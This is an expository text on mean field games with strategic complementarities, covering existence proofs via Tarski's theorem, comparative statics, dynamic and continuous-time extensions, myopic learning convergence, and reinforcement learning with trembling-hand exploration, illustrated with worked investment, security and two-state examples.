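None of these conditions requires a player's payoff to rise with the population state, although all the theorems for finitely many players needed a similar condition. Here f stays fixed throughout the calculation, so only its effect on the gain from a higher state or action matters. For example, stronger competitors may lower a firm's payoff, provided they increase its gain from being stronger.

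The abstracts of both versions mistakenly refer to "necessary conditions" for existence. The theorem proves that the conditions are sufficient. They are not necessary, because the change of variables shows that the computer security game from the section on value iteration has an equilibrium even though its linear dynamics generally violate stochastic supermodularity.

### The existence proof

If players expect a higher population state, they behave in ways that produce a higher one. Tarski's theorem then gives a population state that players produce when they expect it.

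The first three of the proof's five steps concern a single player who takes f as given. In step one, Adlakha and Johari show that an optimal strategy exists and that it maximises the current payoff plus the discounted expected value of the next state. As before, step two is the value iteration argument and step three applies Topkis's theorem. The greatest optimal strategy, p̄(f), and the least one, p̲(f), are nondecreasing in the player's state and in f.

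Step four turns to the population. Suppose everyone plays a strategy σ that is nondecreasing in the state, with the kernel evaluated at f. If states follow the distribution g today, let Q(g) be their distribution tomorrow. For any nondecreasing function h, the average of h under Q(g) is the average under g of

E[h(x′) | x, σ(x), f].

This expectation rises with x because a higher state improves the next state both directly and by leading the player to take a higher action. A higher g therefore gives a higher Q(g), and so does a higher σ or f. Because states are single numbers, their distributions form a complete lattice, and Tarski's theorem gives Q a least and a greatest fixed point. Adlakha and Johari call these d̲(σ, f) and d̄(σ, f), and both rise with σ and f.

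Finally, step five combines the two halves into the maps

Φ̲(f) = d̲(p̲(f), f) and Φ̄(f) = d̄(p̄(f), f).

Both maps are nondecreasing, so Tarski's theorem applies again, and every fixed point of either map is the population state of a mean field equilibrium. The argument needs greatest and least selections because Tarski's theorem concerns functions, while P and D can each return several values.

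In the investment example, Φ̄(z) is z/2 when z is below 1/6 and (1 + z)/2 otherwise, so it jumps from 1/12 to 7/12 at 1/6. Tarski's theorem still applies because the jump is upwards, though a proof based on continuity would fail. The fixed points of Φ̄ are 0 and 1. The equilibrium at 1/6 is not a fixed point of either Φ̄ or Φ̲. Firms there invest in one state but not the other, while each map resolves all ties the same way.

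### Which equilibria lie between the least and the greatest?

Let f̄ be the greatest fixed point of Φ̄ and f̲ the least fixed point of Φ̲. Adlakha and Johari prove that every equilibrium whose strategy is nondecreasing in the state has a population state between f̲ and f̄. They warn that this may fail for other equilibria. When players are indifferent between actions, some optimal strategies may fall as the state rises. The comparison in step four then fails, because a player in a higher state takes a lower action and may end up in a lower state.

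Such equilibria exist. If investing costs 9/7 instead of 1, firms are indifferent when z = 1/2. If they then invest only in state 0, a firm in state 0 reaches state 1 with probability (0 + 1 + 0.5)/3, and a firm in state 1 stays there with probability (1 + 0 + 0.5)/3. Both probabilities equal one half, so the share of firms in state 1 stays at one half.

This equilibrium still lies between 0 and 1 because the bounds also hold for equilibria whose strategies are not nondecreasing. Let (σ, f) be any equilibrium. In every state, σ chooses at most the action that p̄(f) chooses. If everyone switched to p̄(f), with the kernel still evaluated at f, tomorrow's distribution would therefore be at or above f. Since p̄(f) is nondecreasing, every distribution that starts at or above f stays at or above f, and by Tarski's theorem one of these distributions is invariant. Hence f ≤ Φ̄(f). Tarski's theorem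 also shows that the greatest fixed point f̄ is the least upper bound of all distributions that satisfy this inequality, so f ≤ f̄. The same argument gives the lower bound. Each argument needs only one of the two strategies it compares to be nondecreasing, and the extreme optimal strategies always are.

### How the equilibria respond to outside changes

Suppose a parameter θ, such as a subsidy, has increasing differences with (x, a, f) in the payoff and stochastically increasing differences with them in the kernel, and suppose a higher θ does not shift the next state downwards. Adlakha and Johari's comparative-statics theorem then implies that f̲ and f̄ do not fall when θ rises, because a higher θ weakly raises Φ̲ and Φ̄ everywhere and therefore weakly raises their least and greatest fixed points. The theorem orders entire distributions, so the share of players above any threshold does not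 fall, and neither does the average.

Suppose firms in state 1 of the investment example receive a subsidy of θ each period. Investing is then worthwhile when z is at least 1/6 − θ/2. A subsidy of 0.2 leaves the lowest equilibrium at 0 and the highest at 1, but it lowers the middle one from 0.167 to 0.067, even though it makes investing more attractive. The theorem does not cover middle equilibria. Once θ exceeds 1/3, investing is worthwhile even if no other firm is in state 1, so the only equilibrium is z = 1.

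### How good is the approximation?

Real populations are finite, so players who ignore fluctuations in the population state make a mistake. Adlakha and Johari give conditions under which the mistake is small. If all players but one follow σ from a mean field equilibrium (σ, f), and their starting states are drawn independently from f, then the most the remaining player could gain by tracking everyone's state instead of playing σ goes to zero as the number of players grows. The payoff must be bounded, and the payoff and the kernel must be jointly continuous in a and f. For the proof, they refer to their earlier work on discrete states and to similar results by Bodoh-Creed for continuous states.

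With many players, the actual population stays close to f, so payoffs that are continuous in the population stay close to their values at f. If each firm is independently in state 1 with probability 1/6, the standard deviation of the actual share is 0.037 with 100 firms and 0.0037 with 10,000. But if a payoff jumps at some value of f, for instance because a bank fails when exactly half its depositors have left, a tiny fluctuation in the population can change payoffs a lot. Tarski's theorem does not require payoffs to be continuous, so a game with such jumps can have a mean field equilibrium that poorly approximates any finite version of the game.

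The guarantee concerns discounted payoffs, which depend mostly on the near future. In the long run, a finite population may move far from the equilibrium. In the middle equilibrium of the investment example, firms invest only in state 1, and the expected share next period equals today's share, whatever it is, so the population has no tendency to return to 1/6. With 10,000 firms, the share drifts by about 0.3 percentage points a period. This hardly affects a firm that discounts at 0.9, but the share eventually reaches 0 or 1 and stays there.

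### Populations that are still changing

A mean field equilibrium describes a population that is no longer changing, so it does not cover a new technology that is still spreading or an economy that starts poor and grows. Balbus, Dziewulski and colleagues (2022), in *Markov distributional equilibrium dynamics in games with complementarities and no aggregate risk*, also assume infinitely many players, but they let the population change over time and let the players foresee the changes.

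Each player has a private type t, which serves as the state, and types change randomly and independently across players. With infinitely many players, the law of large numbers implies that today's types and actions determine next period's distribution of types. There is then "no aggregate risk", and players are uncertain only about their own future type.

The equilibrium consists of a distribution μ* of types and actions in the first period and a law of motion Γ*, which gives next period's distribution for any distribution today. A player's value satisfies

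v(t, μ) = max over a of { (1 − β) r(t, a, μ) + β E[v(t′, Γ*(μ)) | t, a, μ] },

where r is the current payoff. The factor 1 − β only rescales the units. Two things must match. The players' optimal actions must generate μ* from the initial distribution of types, and the distributions that their actions produce afterwards must be the ones Γ* predicts. Γ* also covers distributions that never arise in equilibrium. Balbus and colleagues call the pair a Markov stationary Nash distributional equilibrium.

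Their assumptions resemble Adlakha and Johari's, but types and actions may have several dimensions, and r and the kernel depend on the joint distribution of types and actions. Under these assumptions, a greatest and a least equilibrium exist, both with nondecreasing laws of motion. The proof starts from the highest distribution and the highest law of motion, computes the players' greatest optimal actions and the distributions that follow, and repeats. The resulting sequence decreases to the greatest equilibrium.

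Complementarity must now also work across time. A higher distribution today must lead players to expect a higher one tomorrow, and this must make a high type tomorrow more valuable, so that players invest more today. Nondecreasing laws of motion provide the first link, and increasing differences between a player's type and the distribution provide the second. Joint distributions of types and actions do not form a lattice, so the proof replaces Tarski's theorem with one that needs bounds only for chains, which are sets in which any two elements can be ranked. The kernel does not need the drop to a worst state used in Balbus, Reffett and Woźny's earlier theorem for finitely many players, so the population need not eventually collapse.

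The investment example meets these assumptions and shows the effect of foresight. The share of firms in state 1 moves from z to (2z + 1)/3 if everyone invests and to 2z/3 if nobody does.

Suppose no firm is in state 1 today. If a firm expects nobody ever to invest, its expected benefit from investing is 0.86, which is less than the cost of 1. If it expects everyone to invest from now on, the benefit is 1.21. So the population can stay at 0 forever or climb towards 1, depending on what firms expect. In the greatest equilibrium, firms invest at every z. In the least equilibrium, they invest only if z is at least 2/7. Starting from z = 0.2, the greatest equilibrium gives the path 0.2, 0.47, 0.64, 0.76, continuing towards 1, while the least gives 0.2, 0.13, 0.09, 0.06, continuing towards 0.

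Balbus and colleagues also show that the whole path rises in the greatest and least equilibria when the initial distribution of types is higher, or when a change makes higher types and actions more attractive. Comparing only steady states can miss these effects. In the example, a subsidy of 0.2 leaves the lowest and highest steady states at 0 and 1 but lowers the threshold in the least equilibrium from 0.29 to 0.11. With the subsidy, a population that starts at 0.2 rises to 1 instead of falling to 0.

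The greatest and least equilibria have steady states, which can be found by applying the law of motion repeatedly from the highest or lowest distribution. From other starting distributions, a nondecreasing law of motion ensures convergence if the first change in the distribution is an increase or decrease in the sense of stochastic dominance. Otherwise, monotonicity alone does not rule out cycles.

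### Status and the limits of the assumptions

Balbus and colleagues introduce their theory with a model of social status. A person with wealth t consumes c and invests the rest, a = t − c, and more investment makes high wealth next period more likely. Each period everyone meets one random other person, with wealth t̃ and consumption c̃, and receives

m(t − t̃) + w(c − c̃),

where m and w are increasing and concave. People enjoy being richer than those they meet, and concavity means that an extra unit of wealth matters most to those who are behind. If others become richer, catching up becomes more valuable, so everyone wants to invest more. The model also shows why payoffs need not rise with the population, since richer neighbours make everybody feel worse.

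The paper states that this model meets its assumptions for any concave w, but that is true only if w is linear. If w is strictly concave, giving up consumption to invest hurts more when the people one meets consume more, because one is already further behind them. Let w(y) = y − y²/4 and suppose a person with wealth 1 invests all of it instead of consuming it. If the people they meet have no wealth, they lose w(1) − w(0) = 0.75 in status. If the people they meet have wealth 1 and consume it all, they lose w(0) − w(−1) = 1.25. A richer population can therefore discourage investment, which violates the required increasing differences. With a linear w, the loss is the same in both cases, the assumptions hold, and giving more weight to wealth in status raises investment along the whole path.

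Balbus and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover the standard models of wealth inequality, in which households live forever and save against bad luck. In those models, the interest rate falls when the population holds more capital, so an extra unit of one's own capital may be worth less. Their result does hold in a version where people live for two periods and care enough about losing interest income to save more when the rate drops.

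Weaker assumptions are enough for steady states alone. *Mean Field Equilibrium* (Light and Weintraub, 2019) gives conditions for a unique equilibrium and more general existence and comparative-statics results, and applies them to dynamic oligopoly and to macroeconomic models with unequal households.

### Continuous time

Mathematicians have studied similar games in continuous time as mean field games, which Lasry and Lions and, independently, Huang, Malhamé and Caines introduced. Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), in *Submodular Mean Field Games*, brought complementarities to a broad class of these games. Their players minimise costs, so the assumption is that costs are submodular, which is the same as payoffs being supermodular. Each player controls the drift of a randomly moving state over a fixed length of time, and the population is represented by the path of its distribution over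 that time. A solution can therefore describe a population in transition, as the equilibrium of Balbus and colleagues can.

The proof compares entire trajectories driven by the same noise, without examining the value function or the kernel. Let X be the best trajectory against a lower population path and X̄ the best against a higher one. A player can follow whichever of the two is currently higher by copying its control and switching when they cross, and can follow whichever is currently lower in the same way. At every moment, these two new trajectories together occupy the same positions and use the same controls as X and X̄, so the two pairs have the same total cost against any given population path.

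Now suppose X is sometimes above X̄. Against the higher population path, the upper trajectory can't cost less than X̄, which is optimal there. The upper and lower trajectories have the same total cost as X and X̄, so the lower trajectory can't cost more than X against that path. Because costs are submodular, a lower population path reduces the cost of low positions relative to high ones. The lower trajectory is therefore at least as good as X against the lower path. Since X is the only optimum there, the lower trajectory must equal X, so X never goes above X̄. Best responses therefore rise with the population path, and by Tarski's theorem the solutions form a complete lattice.

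This explains how the result can allow linear dynamics, which fail the kernel conditions of Adlakha and Johari. But the cost must split into one part that depends on the player's state and control and another that depends on the player's state and the population, much like the payoffs in their separable games. The state must also be a single number, since paths in several dimensions can pass each other without crossing, and the size of the noise must not depend on the state or the control.

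The existence of an equilibrium does not require players' objectives to depend continuously on the population. In one example, each player is penalized by the squared distance between their final position and a target, and the target jumps from 0 to 1 when the population's average reaches 0. Theorems that rely on continuity do not cover this game.

Much of the mean field literature assumes the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition, under which, roughly, a position becomes more costly as more players crowd into it. Together with standard assumptions, this condition ensures a unique equilibrium. Submodular costs have roughly the opposite effect. The cost of a high position relative to a low one falls when other players' positions are high, so several equilibria are natural. *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) analyses learning separately under the Lasry–Lions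 condition and in the supermodular case.

Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues (2022), in *A unifying framework for submodular mean field games*, identify what these arguments have in common. They apply it to states that follow a finite Markov chain, players who can make their state jump, states confined to an interval, and players who choose when to leave the game. In some of these cases they also allow common noise, a shock such as a recession that hits everyone at once. The population state is then random, which Balbus and colleagues rule out. Some equilibria depend only on the common shock, without further randomness. Until then, researchers could prove that such equilibria exist mainly under conditions that also made the equilibrium unique. *Strong solutions to submodular mean field games with common noise* (2022) further develops the submodular approach to these equilibria for games that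 may have more than one.

In *Multiple equilibria in mean-field game models for large oligopolies with strategic complementarities*, Dianetti, Federico and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to markets with many firms, where each firm's selling price depends on its rivals' output. They prove that equilibria exist and show how these equilibria change with a parameter that measures the strength of this dependence. They then compute the lowest and highest equilibria numerically to see how the parameter determines whether the market has one equilibrium or several.

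## How do myopic learning dynamics converge?

A mean field equilibrium is a population state that reproduces itself when players expect it to last. Adlakha and Johari study two procedures that could take a population from another state to an equilibrium, best-response dynamics and myopic learning dynamics. If payoffs and the kernel are continuous, both converge to the least equilibrium when everyone starts in the lowest state, and to the greatest when everyone starts in the highest.

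### The two procedures

The procedures reuse two maps from the existence proof, the least optimal strategy p̲(f) and the lowest distribution d̲(σ, f) that σ reproduces when the kernel is evaluated at f. The lower version of best-response dynamics runs as follows:

1. Start from the population state f₀ in which every player is in the lowest state.
2. Compute the strategy σₜ = p̲(fₜ).
3. Set fₜ₊₁ = d̲(σₜ, fₜ) and return to step 2.

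The lower version of myopic learning dynamics changes the last step:

1. Every player starts in the lowest state.
2. Players observe the current population state fₜ and compute σₜ = p̲(fₜ).
3. They play σₜ for one period. Their states move according to the kernel, the new distribution of states is fₜ₊₁, and they return to step 2.

The upper versions start with everyone in the highest state and use the greatest optimal strategy p̄. The upper version of best-response dynamics also uses the highest distribution d̄.

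In the investment example of the previous section, a firm reaches state 1 with probability (x + a + z)/3, and every firm invests when the share z of firms in state 1 is above 1/6. Starting from z = 0.5, three rounds of best-response dynamics give z = 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94, while three rounds of myopic learning give 0.67, 0.78 and 0.85. Both approach 1, but a round of best-response dynamics represents an indefinitely long stretch of play, while a round of myopic learning is one period.

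Adlakha and Johari find best-response dynamics unsatisfactory because each round requires the long-run distribution of a Markov chain, which takes a lot of computation, and because it is hard to imagine real players working it out before they choose. When the kernel depends on the population, the procedure also doesn't compute where current strategies would lead. If all firms kept investing from z = 0.5, the share in state 1 would go to 1, but the procedure gives 0.75 because it holds the kernel at z = 0.5 while the firms' states settle.

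### What myopic players get wrong

Players in this model are myopic only in assuming that the population state will stay as it is today. In every period they solve an infinite-horizon dynamic programme that accounts for how today's action affects their own future states, actions and payoffs. Adlakha and Johari compare this to model predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller plans far ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the resulting state.

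Neumann (2020), in *A Myopic Adjustment Process for Mean Field Games*, defends the same assumption in continuous time. Players in that model generally cannot compute an optimal strategy against a changing population, but if they forecast that it will stay constant, they face a standard problem they can solve. They also have no reason to act strategically towards one another, because each is too small to influence the others. Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, argue more broadly against assuming that players know all the relevant probabilities. When shocks hit everyone at once, such players would have to treat the whole distribution of the population as a state variable, which Moll and Ryzhik consider unrealistic in many applications. They propose other kinds of expectations, including adaptive learning.

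The obvious objection to myopic learning is that the forecast errors are predictable. While the population is rising, myopic players always expect it to be lower than it turns out to be, and a sensible player might notice this after a few periods. Because of complementarity, a player who foresaw the rise would value high states more and so choose an action at least as high as the myopic one. Myopia therefore keeps actions lower while the population is rising and, by the same argument, higher while it is falling. The error shrinks as the population settles, and the forecast is correct in the limit.

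### Why the population can only rise

Let T(g, σ, f) be tomorrow's distribution of states if states follow g today, everyone plays σ and the kernel is evaluated at f. The existence proof in the previous section showed that this distribution does not fall when g, σ or f rises, as long as the strategies are nondecreasing in the state. It also showed that p̲(f) is nondecreasing in the state and rises with f. One round of myopic learning therefore applies the map

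G(f) = T(f, p̲(f), f),

which is nondecreasing, since a higher f raises all three arguments.

Everyone starts in the lowest state, so f₁ cannot be below f₀. Higher population states lead to higher strategies, so σ₁ ≥ σ₀. Applying G to f₁ ≥ f₀ gives f₂ ≥ f₁, so σ₂ ≥ σ₁, and so on. The population and the strategies change at the same time, but neither decreases.

Both sequences converge, to limits that we denote f* and σ*. For any threshold, the share of players at or above it never falls and cannot exceed 1. The action prescribed in any given state also never falls, and actions are bounded.

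The population also never overshoots the least equilibrium f̲. The strategy p̲(f̲) reproduces f̲, so G(f̲) = f̲. Since f₀ ≤ f̲, applying G repeatedly to both sides gives fₜ ≤ f̲ in every round, so f* ≤ f̲.

It remains to show that the limit is an equilibrium, and this step uses continuity. Adlakha and Johari assume that the payoff and the kernel are jointly continuous in the state, the action and the population state. Their proof then treats p̲(f), the smallest strategy that is optimal against f, as continuous in f. This is too strong, since p̲(f) can jump where players are indifferent, as it does in the example below. Along a rising path, however, a weaker property is enough. The limit strategy σ* is optimal against f*, because if another action were strictly better in the limit, it would already have been better in some late round. So σ* is at least p̲(f*). But fₜ ≤ f* in every round, so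 σₜ = p̲(fₜ) is at most p̲(f*), and so is σ*. Hence σ* = p̲(f*). Taking limits on both sides of fₜ₊₁ = T(fₜ, σₜ, fₜ) then gives f* = T(f*, σ*, f*), so players who expect f* reproduce it. Since f* is an equilibrium and lies at or below the least one, it is the least one.

The proof of the upper version is symmetric. Best-response dynamics rise for the same reason, since each round applies the nondecreasing map Φ̲(f) = d̲(p̲(f), f). When both processes start from the bottom, the myopic population is never above the best-response population in any round. If the myopic population is at or below the best-response population g at some date, its next state is at most G(g). The best-response population moves up from g to a distribution that is invariant under p̲(g), so one period of play from g cannot carry the population past that distribution.

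This argument needs only a lowest starting point and limits of rising sequences, not Tarski's theorem, so it gives a second proof that an equilibrium exists and a way to compute it. Adlakha and Johari note that a similar argument, based on Kleene's fixed-point theorem, covers multidimensional states, whose distributions do not form a lattice. It requires continuity and a set of available actions that does not depend on the state. Dianetti and colleagues prove that best-response iteration converges in their general framework, and they too need continuity only along monotone sequences. Each round of their iteration revises the population's whole path, so it describes learning between repeated plays of a game, whereas myopic learning happens during a single play.

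For the separable games from the section on value iteration, the convergence result applies to the destinations players choose, not to their actions. In the computer-security game, the security level an owner aims for from a given state rises from round to round, but average investment may well fall as machines become safer.

### An example with two states

Suppose a player's state x is 0 or 1, and the action a is 0 or 1. The payoff is x − 0.27a, the discount factor is 0.9, and m is the share of players in state 1. The probability of being in state 1 next period is

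0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1m + 0.4am.

Acting is more effective when more players are in state 1, and the game meets all six of Adlakha and Johari's conditions.

A player's current state does not affect the next one, so being in state 1 instead of state 0 is worth only the difference in current payoff, which is 1. Acting raises the probability of state 1 by 0.2 + 0.4m, which is worth 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.4m) = 0.18 + 0.36m. This exceeds the cost of 0.27 when m is above 0.25. Everybody then acts, and the next share is 0.3 + 0.5m. When m is below 0.25, nobody acts and the next share is 0.1 + 0.1m.

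| Period | From 0 | From 0.24 | From 0.26 | From 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.260 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.124 | 0.430 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.112 | 0.515 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.558 | 0.65 |
| Limit | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first and last columns show the lower and upper versions of myopic learning, which end at the least and greatest equilibria, 1/9 and 0.6. Players who cared only about today's payoff would never act, because the benefit arrives a period later, so every path would end at 1/9.

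This example is an easy case for myopic learning because being in state 1 is always worth 1, so a wrong forecast of m does not change anyone's choice, and players with perfect foresight would behave identically. Best-response dynamics also give the same numbers, because the population's next state does not depend on its current one, so it settles in a single period when the kernel is held fixed.

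Foresight matters in the investment example. When firms are forward-looking, a population that starts at z = 0.1 or 0.2 can follow a rising or a falling path, depending on what firms expect. Myopic firms always take the rising path from 0.2 and the falling path from 0.1, so assuming the cruder forecast gives a single predicted path from each of these starting points.

The two-state example also shows why continuity is needed for the limit to be an equilibrium. Suppose the cost of acting drops from 0.27 to 0.01 once m reaches 1/9, perhaps because a shared facility opens. The six conditions still hold. From m = 0 the population again rises through 0.1, 0.11 and 0.111 towards 1/9 but never reaches it, so nobody ever acts. At m = 1/9, however, everybody would want to act, so the limit is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is 0.6.

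### Starting from somewhere else

Few real populations start with everyone in the lowest or the highest state. Adlakha and Johari suggest that a low start could describe a network just before a better security technology arrives, and the path would then show how the owners adapt. The argument also works when the population starts at an existing equilibrium. If a change such as a subsidy makes higher states and actions more attractive in the sense of the comparative-statics theorem, the population cannot move down in its first step from the old least equilibrium. Monotonicity then keeps it rising, and given continuity, it converges to an equilibrium of the new game.

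In the two-state example, acting is worth 0.22 when m = 1/9. A subsidy of 0.07 cuts the cost to 0.20, so everybody acts and the share jumps to 0.36. This is above 0.25, the point past which acting is worth its full cost, so the subsidy can end after one period and the share will still rise to 0.6 and stay there.

For an arbitrary start g₀, the order-preserving property still gives bounds. Let fₜ be the lower myopic path, and suppose it is at or below gₜ at some date. Players who face gₜ choose actions at least as high as p̲(gₜ), which is at least as high as p̲(fₜ). Therefore

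fₜ₊₁ = T(fₜ, p̲(fₜ), fₜ) ≤ T(gₜ, p̲(gₜ), gₜ) ≤ gₜ₊₁.

The lower path always stays at or below the new path, and the upper path stays at or above it. This holds however players break ties, even if different players break them differently. So every myopic path eventually lies between the least and greatest equilibria, up to a vanishing error. If these two equilibria are the same, the population converges to that equilibrium from any starting point.

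If the bounds differ, they do not determine where play ends up. In the two-state example, the path from 0.24 converges to 1/9, while the path from 0.26 converges to 0.6. If m is exactly 0.25, players are indifferent, and the share stays there only if 5/12 of them happen to act. After any slight departure, the share moves to 1/9 or 0.6.

A path can also fail to converge. With two states, this cannot happen if players always break ties the same way, because any two shares can be ranked. The first step therefore goes either up or down, and the path continues in that direction. With three states, some distributions cannot be ranked against each other, and the population can then cycle.

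For example, let the state x be 0, 1 or 2, and let players earn x each period. A player who does not pay 0.1 drops to state 0. Let u be the share of players in state 1 or 2, and v the share in state 2. A player who pays reaches at least state 1 with probability 0.5 + v (capped at 1) and reaches state 2 with probability u − 0.5 (or 0 if that is negative). Paying is always worthwhile, because it gives at least an even chance of reaching at least state 1. If 20% of players are in state 0, 60% in state 1 and 20% in state 2, the shares next period are 30%, 40% and 30%. The period after that, they return to 20%, 60% and 20%, and they keep alternating forever.

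This game is contrived, but it satisfies the six conditions and is continuous. The lower path ends with half the players in state 0 and half in state 1, and the upper path with half in state 1 and half in state 2. The cycle lies between these limits, as it must. It goes around another equilibrium, which has 25% of players in state 0, 50% in state 1 and 25% in state 2, but never reaches it.

### Convergence near an equilibrium

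Neumann's results cover some of these intermediate starts and do not assume complementarities. Neumann's model has finitely many states and actions and runs in continuous time. At each moment, players use a strategy that would be optimal if the population stayed as it is. The resting points of this process are exactly the stationary equilibria.

Suppose only one strategy is optimal at some equilibrium. By continuity it remains the only optimal strategy for all nearby populations, so every player keeps to it while the population stays nearby. If the transition rates under that strategy don't depend on the population, and players can get from every state to every other, the population returns to the equilibrium exponentially fast. If the rates depend on the population, Neumann needs an additional stability condition on how the flow responds to small changes. Such a condition excludes behaviour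 like that in the cycling example, where paying is always the only optimal strategy but small departures from the middle equilibrium do not die out.

The argument fails when several strategies are optimal at the equilibrium, because even when the population is arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, players may switch to a strategy that pushes it away. This happens at 0.25 in the two-state example.

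Neumann illustrates the process with customers who choose between two mobile-phone providers and prefer the one with more customers. Switching is costly and takes effect after a random delay, and customers occasionally change provider by accident. Suppose the two providers are equally good, requested switches happen at rate 1, accidental ones at rate 0.1, the discount rate is 0.1 and the cost of trying to switch is 3 per unit of time. Neumann's formulas then give thresholds of 27% and 73% for the first provider's share. Below 27%, its customers try to leave and its share falls to 9%. Above 73%, the other provider's customers try to join and the share rises to 91%. Between the thresholds, nobody tries to switch, and accidental changes bring the share to 50%. All three equilibria attract nearby populations, so the starting share determines the outcome.

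Neumann describes convergence from every starting point as a much harder question and answers it only for games with two relevant strategies. Even then, the theorem does not rule out that the population stays forever among the states where both strategies are optimal, so the analyst has to settle that case by hand.

### Finitely many players

With finitely many players, chance moves the population away from the path described so far. Adlakha and Johari state that if the states are discrete, the population after any given number of rounds gets arbitrarily close to that path as the number of players grows. But a population of fixed size can still drift far from the path in the long run, as in the previous section's investment example.

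Suppose 50 players are near the least equilibrium of the two-state example. On average between five and six of them are in state 1, but if the number reaches 13, the share in state 1 exceeds 0.25 and everybody starts acting. This happens by chance in roughly 0.3% of rounds, so over 1,000 rounds the share will very probably have risen to near 0.6. With 1,000 players it practically never happens, because more than 250 would have to be in state 1, when the expected number is 111 and the standard deviation is about 10.

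### The computer-security simulation

Adlakha and Johari's 2010 preprint tests myopic learning in a version of the security game. A machine's security level x is a whole number from 0 to 50, and its owner can raise it by any whole number a from 0 to 25 at a cost of c per unit. The next level is x + a plus a random change of −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, limited to the range 0 to 50. The probability of a direct breach is p(x) = 1/(1 + 0.05x), which falls from 1 at level 0 to 0.29 at level 50. As in the earlier version, a machine that escapes a direct breach is infected by another with probability η, the average of p over the network, and either event costs 1. The discount factor is 0.75.

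Every machine starts at level 0. In each round, value iteration finds the best strategy against the current population, and the kernel gives the next population exactly, as if there were infinitely many machines. Adlakha and Johari ran 1,000 rounds, which took eight to ten minutes on a desktop computer of the time, and treated the final population as the equilibrium.

Adlakha and Johari first vary the cost c. As c rises from 0.005 to 0.01 and 0.05, the final distribution shifts towards lower security, as the comparative-statics theorem predicts. They then keep c at 0.05 and make the noise less favourable, changing the probabilities of moving down and up from 0.4 each to 0.45 and 0.35, and then to 0.5 and 0.3. Security becomes concentrated at low levels even though the average drift is only −0.1 or −0.2 per round. They conclude that a network administrator should try to stop security from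 decaying quickly.

The parameters determine how much the owners invest, and therefore how informative these runs are about learning. An extra unit of security raises the chance of avoiding a direct breach by at most 1/21, and avoiding it is worth 1 − η. The benefit starts next period, and with a discount factor of 0.75 the weights on all future periods sum to 3, so a unit is worth at most (1 − η)/7. In the first round every machine is at level 0 and η is 1, so protection is worth nothing and nobody invests, whatever the cost. Some machines must rise by chance before the other owners have a reason to invest.

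With c = 0.05, investing can be worthwhile only if 1 − η exceeds 0.35. Under the two less favourable kinds of noise, a network without investment settles at an average level of 3.5 or 1.5, where 1 − η is below 0.15. So nobody invests in those runs, and the distribution changes only through the direct effect of the noise. Even with the original noise, the break-even point is about 0.47 by a more exact calculation, while 1 − η reaches only about 0.44 after 1,000 rounds without investment. The runs with lower costs, where investment starts early, better illustrate complementarity.

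The stopping rule is also weak. Adlakha and Johari report that in the last round the population changed by less than 0.0005 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of states. Changes of that size could add up to 0.5 over another 1,000 rounds. With c = 0.05 and the original noise, machines that nobody invests in would eventually spread evenly over all 51 levels, but after 1,000 rounds their distribution is still about 0.14 away from the even one.

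In another experiment, Adlakha and Johari multiply the expected loss from infection by an interaction parameter, which is 0.9 for machines that communicate a lot and 0.1 for those that communicate little. Average security is low when every machine has the high value, but replacing even a small fraction of them with low-interaction machines raises the average for the whole network. At the start, avoiding a direct breach is worth 0.9 to the owner of a low-interaction machine but only 0.1 to the owner of a high-interaction one. Owners of low-interaction machines therefore invest from the first round, which lowers η and gives the others a reason to invest.

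The last test replaces the infinite population with 50 or 1,000 machines, with c = 0.05. With 50 machines, the distance from the infinite-population path can be large and grows over time. With 1,000, it is considerably smaller, and the final distribution is very close to the infinite-population one. Sampling error alone would shrink by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 1,000/50. Because owners invest very little at this cost, the test mostly measures sampling error. It does not show how finite populations behave when one owner's investment prompts others to invest, in which case a chance fluctuation could move the whole network from one equilibrium to another.

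## How do players learn when they do not know the game?

Myopic learning assumes that players know the payoffs and the transition kernel and can observe the population state. The owner of one computer in a large network knows none of these exactly, and learns the value of protection mainly by trying it. *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Lee, Rengarajan and colleagues, 2021) examines whether such players can still reach an equilibrium. It studies games with finitely many states and actions and very many players, under nearly the same conditions as Adlakha and Johari.

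### Exploration and trembling hands

Players who do not know the game must sometimes try actions that look inferior, or they may never discover that one of them is better. A common method in reinforcement learning (machine learning from rewards) is to take the apparently best action with probability 1 − ε and a random other action with probability ε.

Lee and colleagues object that players can lose a lot by adding randomness to a strategy that is optimal without it. Suppose option A leads to a situation where the right move earns 10 and any other move loses 20, while option B earns 8 for certain. A player who always makes the right move should choose A. But if randomness leads the player to a wrong move 10% of the time, A earns only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, so B is better.

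Players are therefore restricted to trembling-hand strategies, which put probability 1 − ε on one action in each state and split ε equally among the others. A trembling-hand-perfect mean field equilibrium (T-MFE) pairs a strategy with a population state. The strategy is the best trembling-hand strategy when the population state is held fixed, and the population state stays the same when all players use that strategy, slips included. The name comes from the game theorist Reinhard Selten, who studied slips that become ever rarer, whereas here ε stays fixed.

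Exploration by everyone also moves the population. In the two-state example of the previous section, players act if the share m in state 1 is above 0.25, and slips do not change this threshold. They do change the equilibria:

| Probability of a slip | Low equilibrium | High equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.45 | None | 0.31 |

When the frequency of slips exceeds about 0.42, enough players act by accident to push the share past 0.25, and the low equilibrium disappears. So the amount of exploration can determine which equilibrium a population reaches.

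### When the game is known

Let Q(x, a) be a player's expected discounted payoff from taking action a in state x and following the best trembling-hand strategy afterwards, with the population fixed at f. It satisfies

Q(x, a) = π(x, a, f) + β E[G(x′) | x, a, f],

where G(x′) is 1 − ε times the highest Q in state x′ plus ε times the average Q of the other actions there. Starting from any guess for Q and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives the solution, because each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor β.

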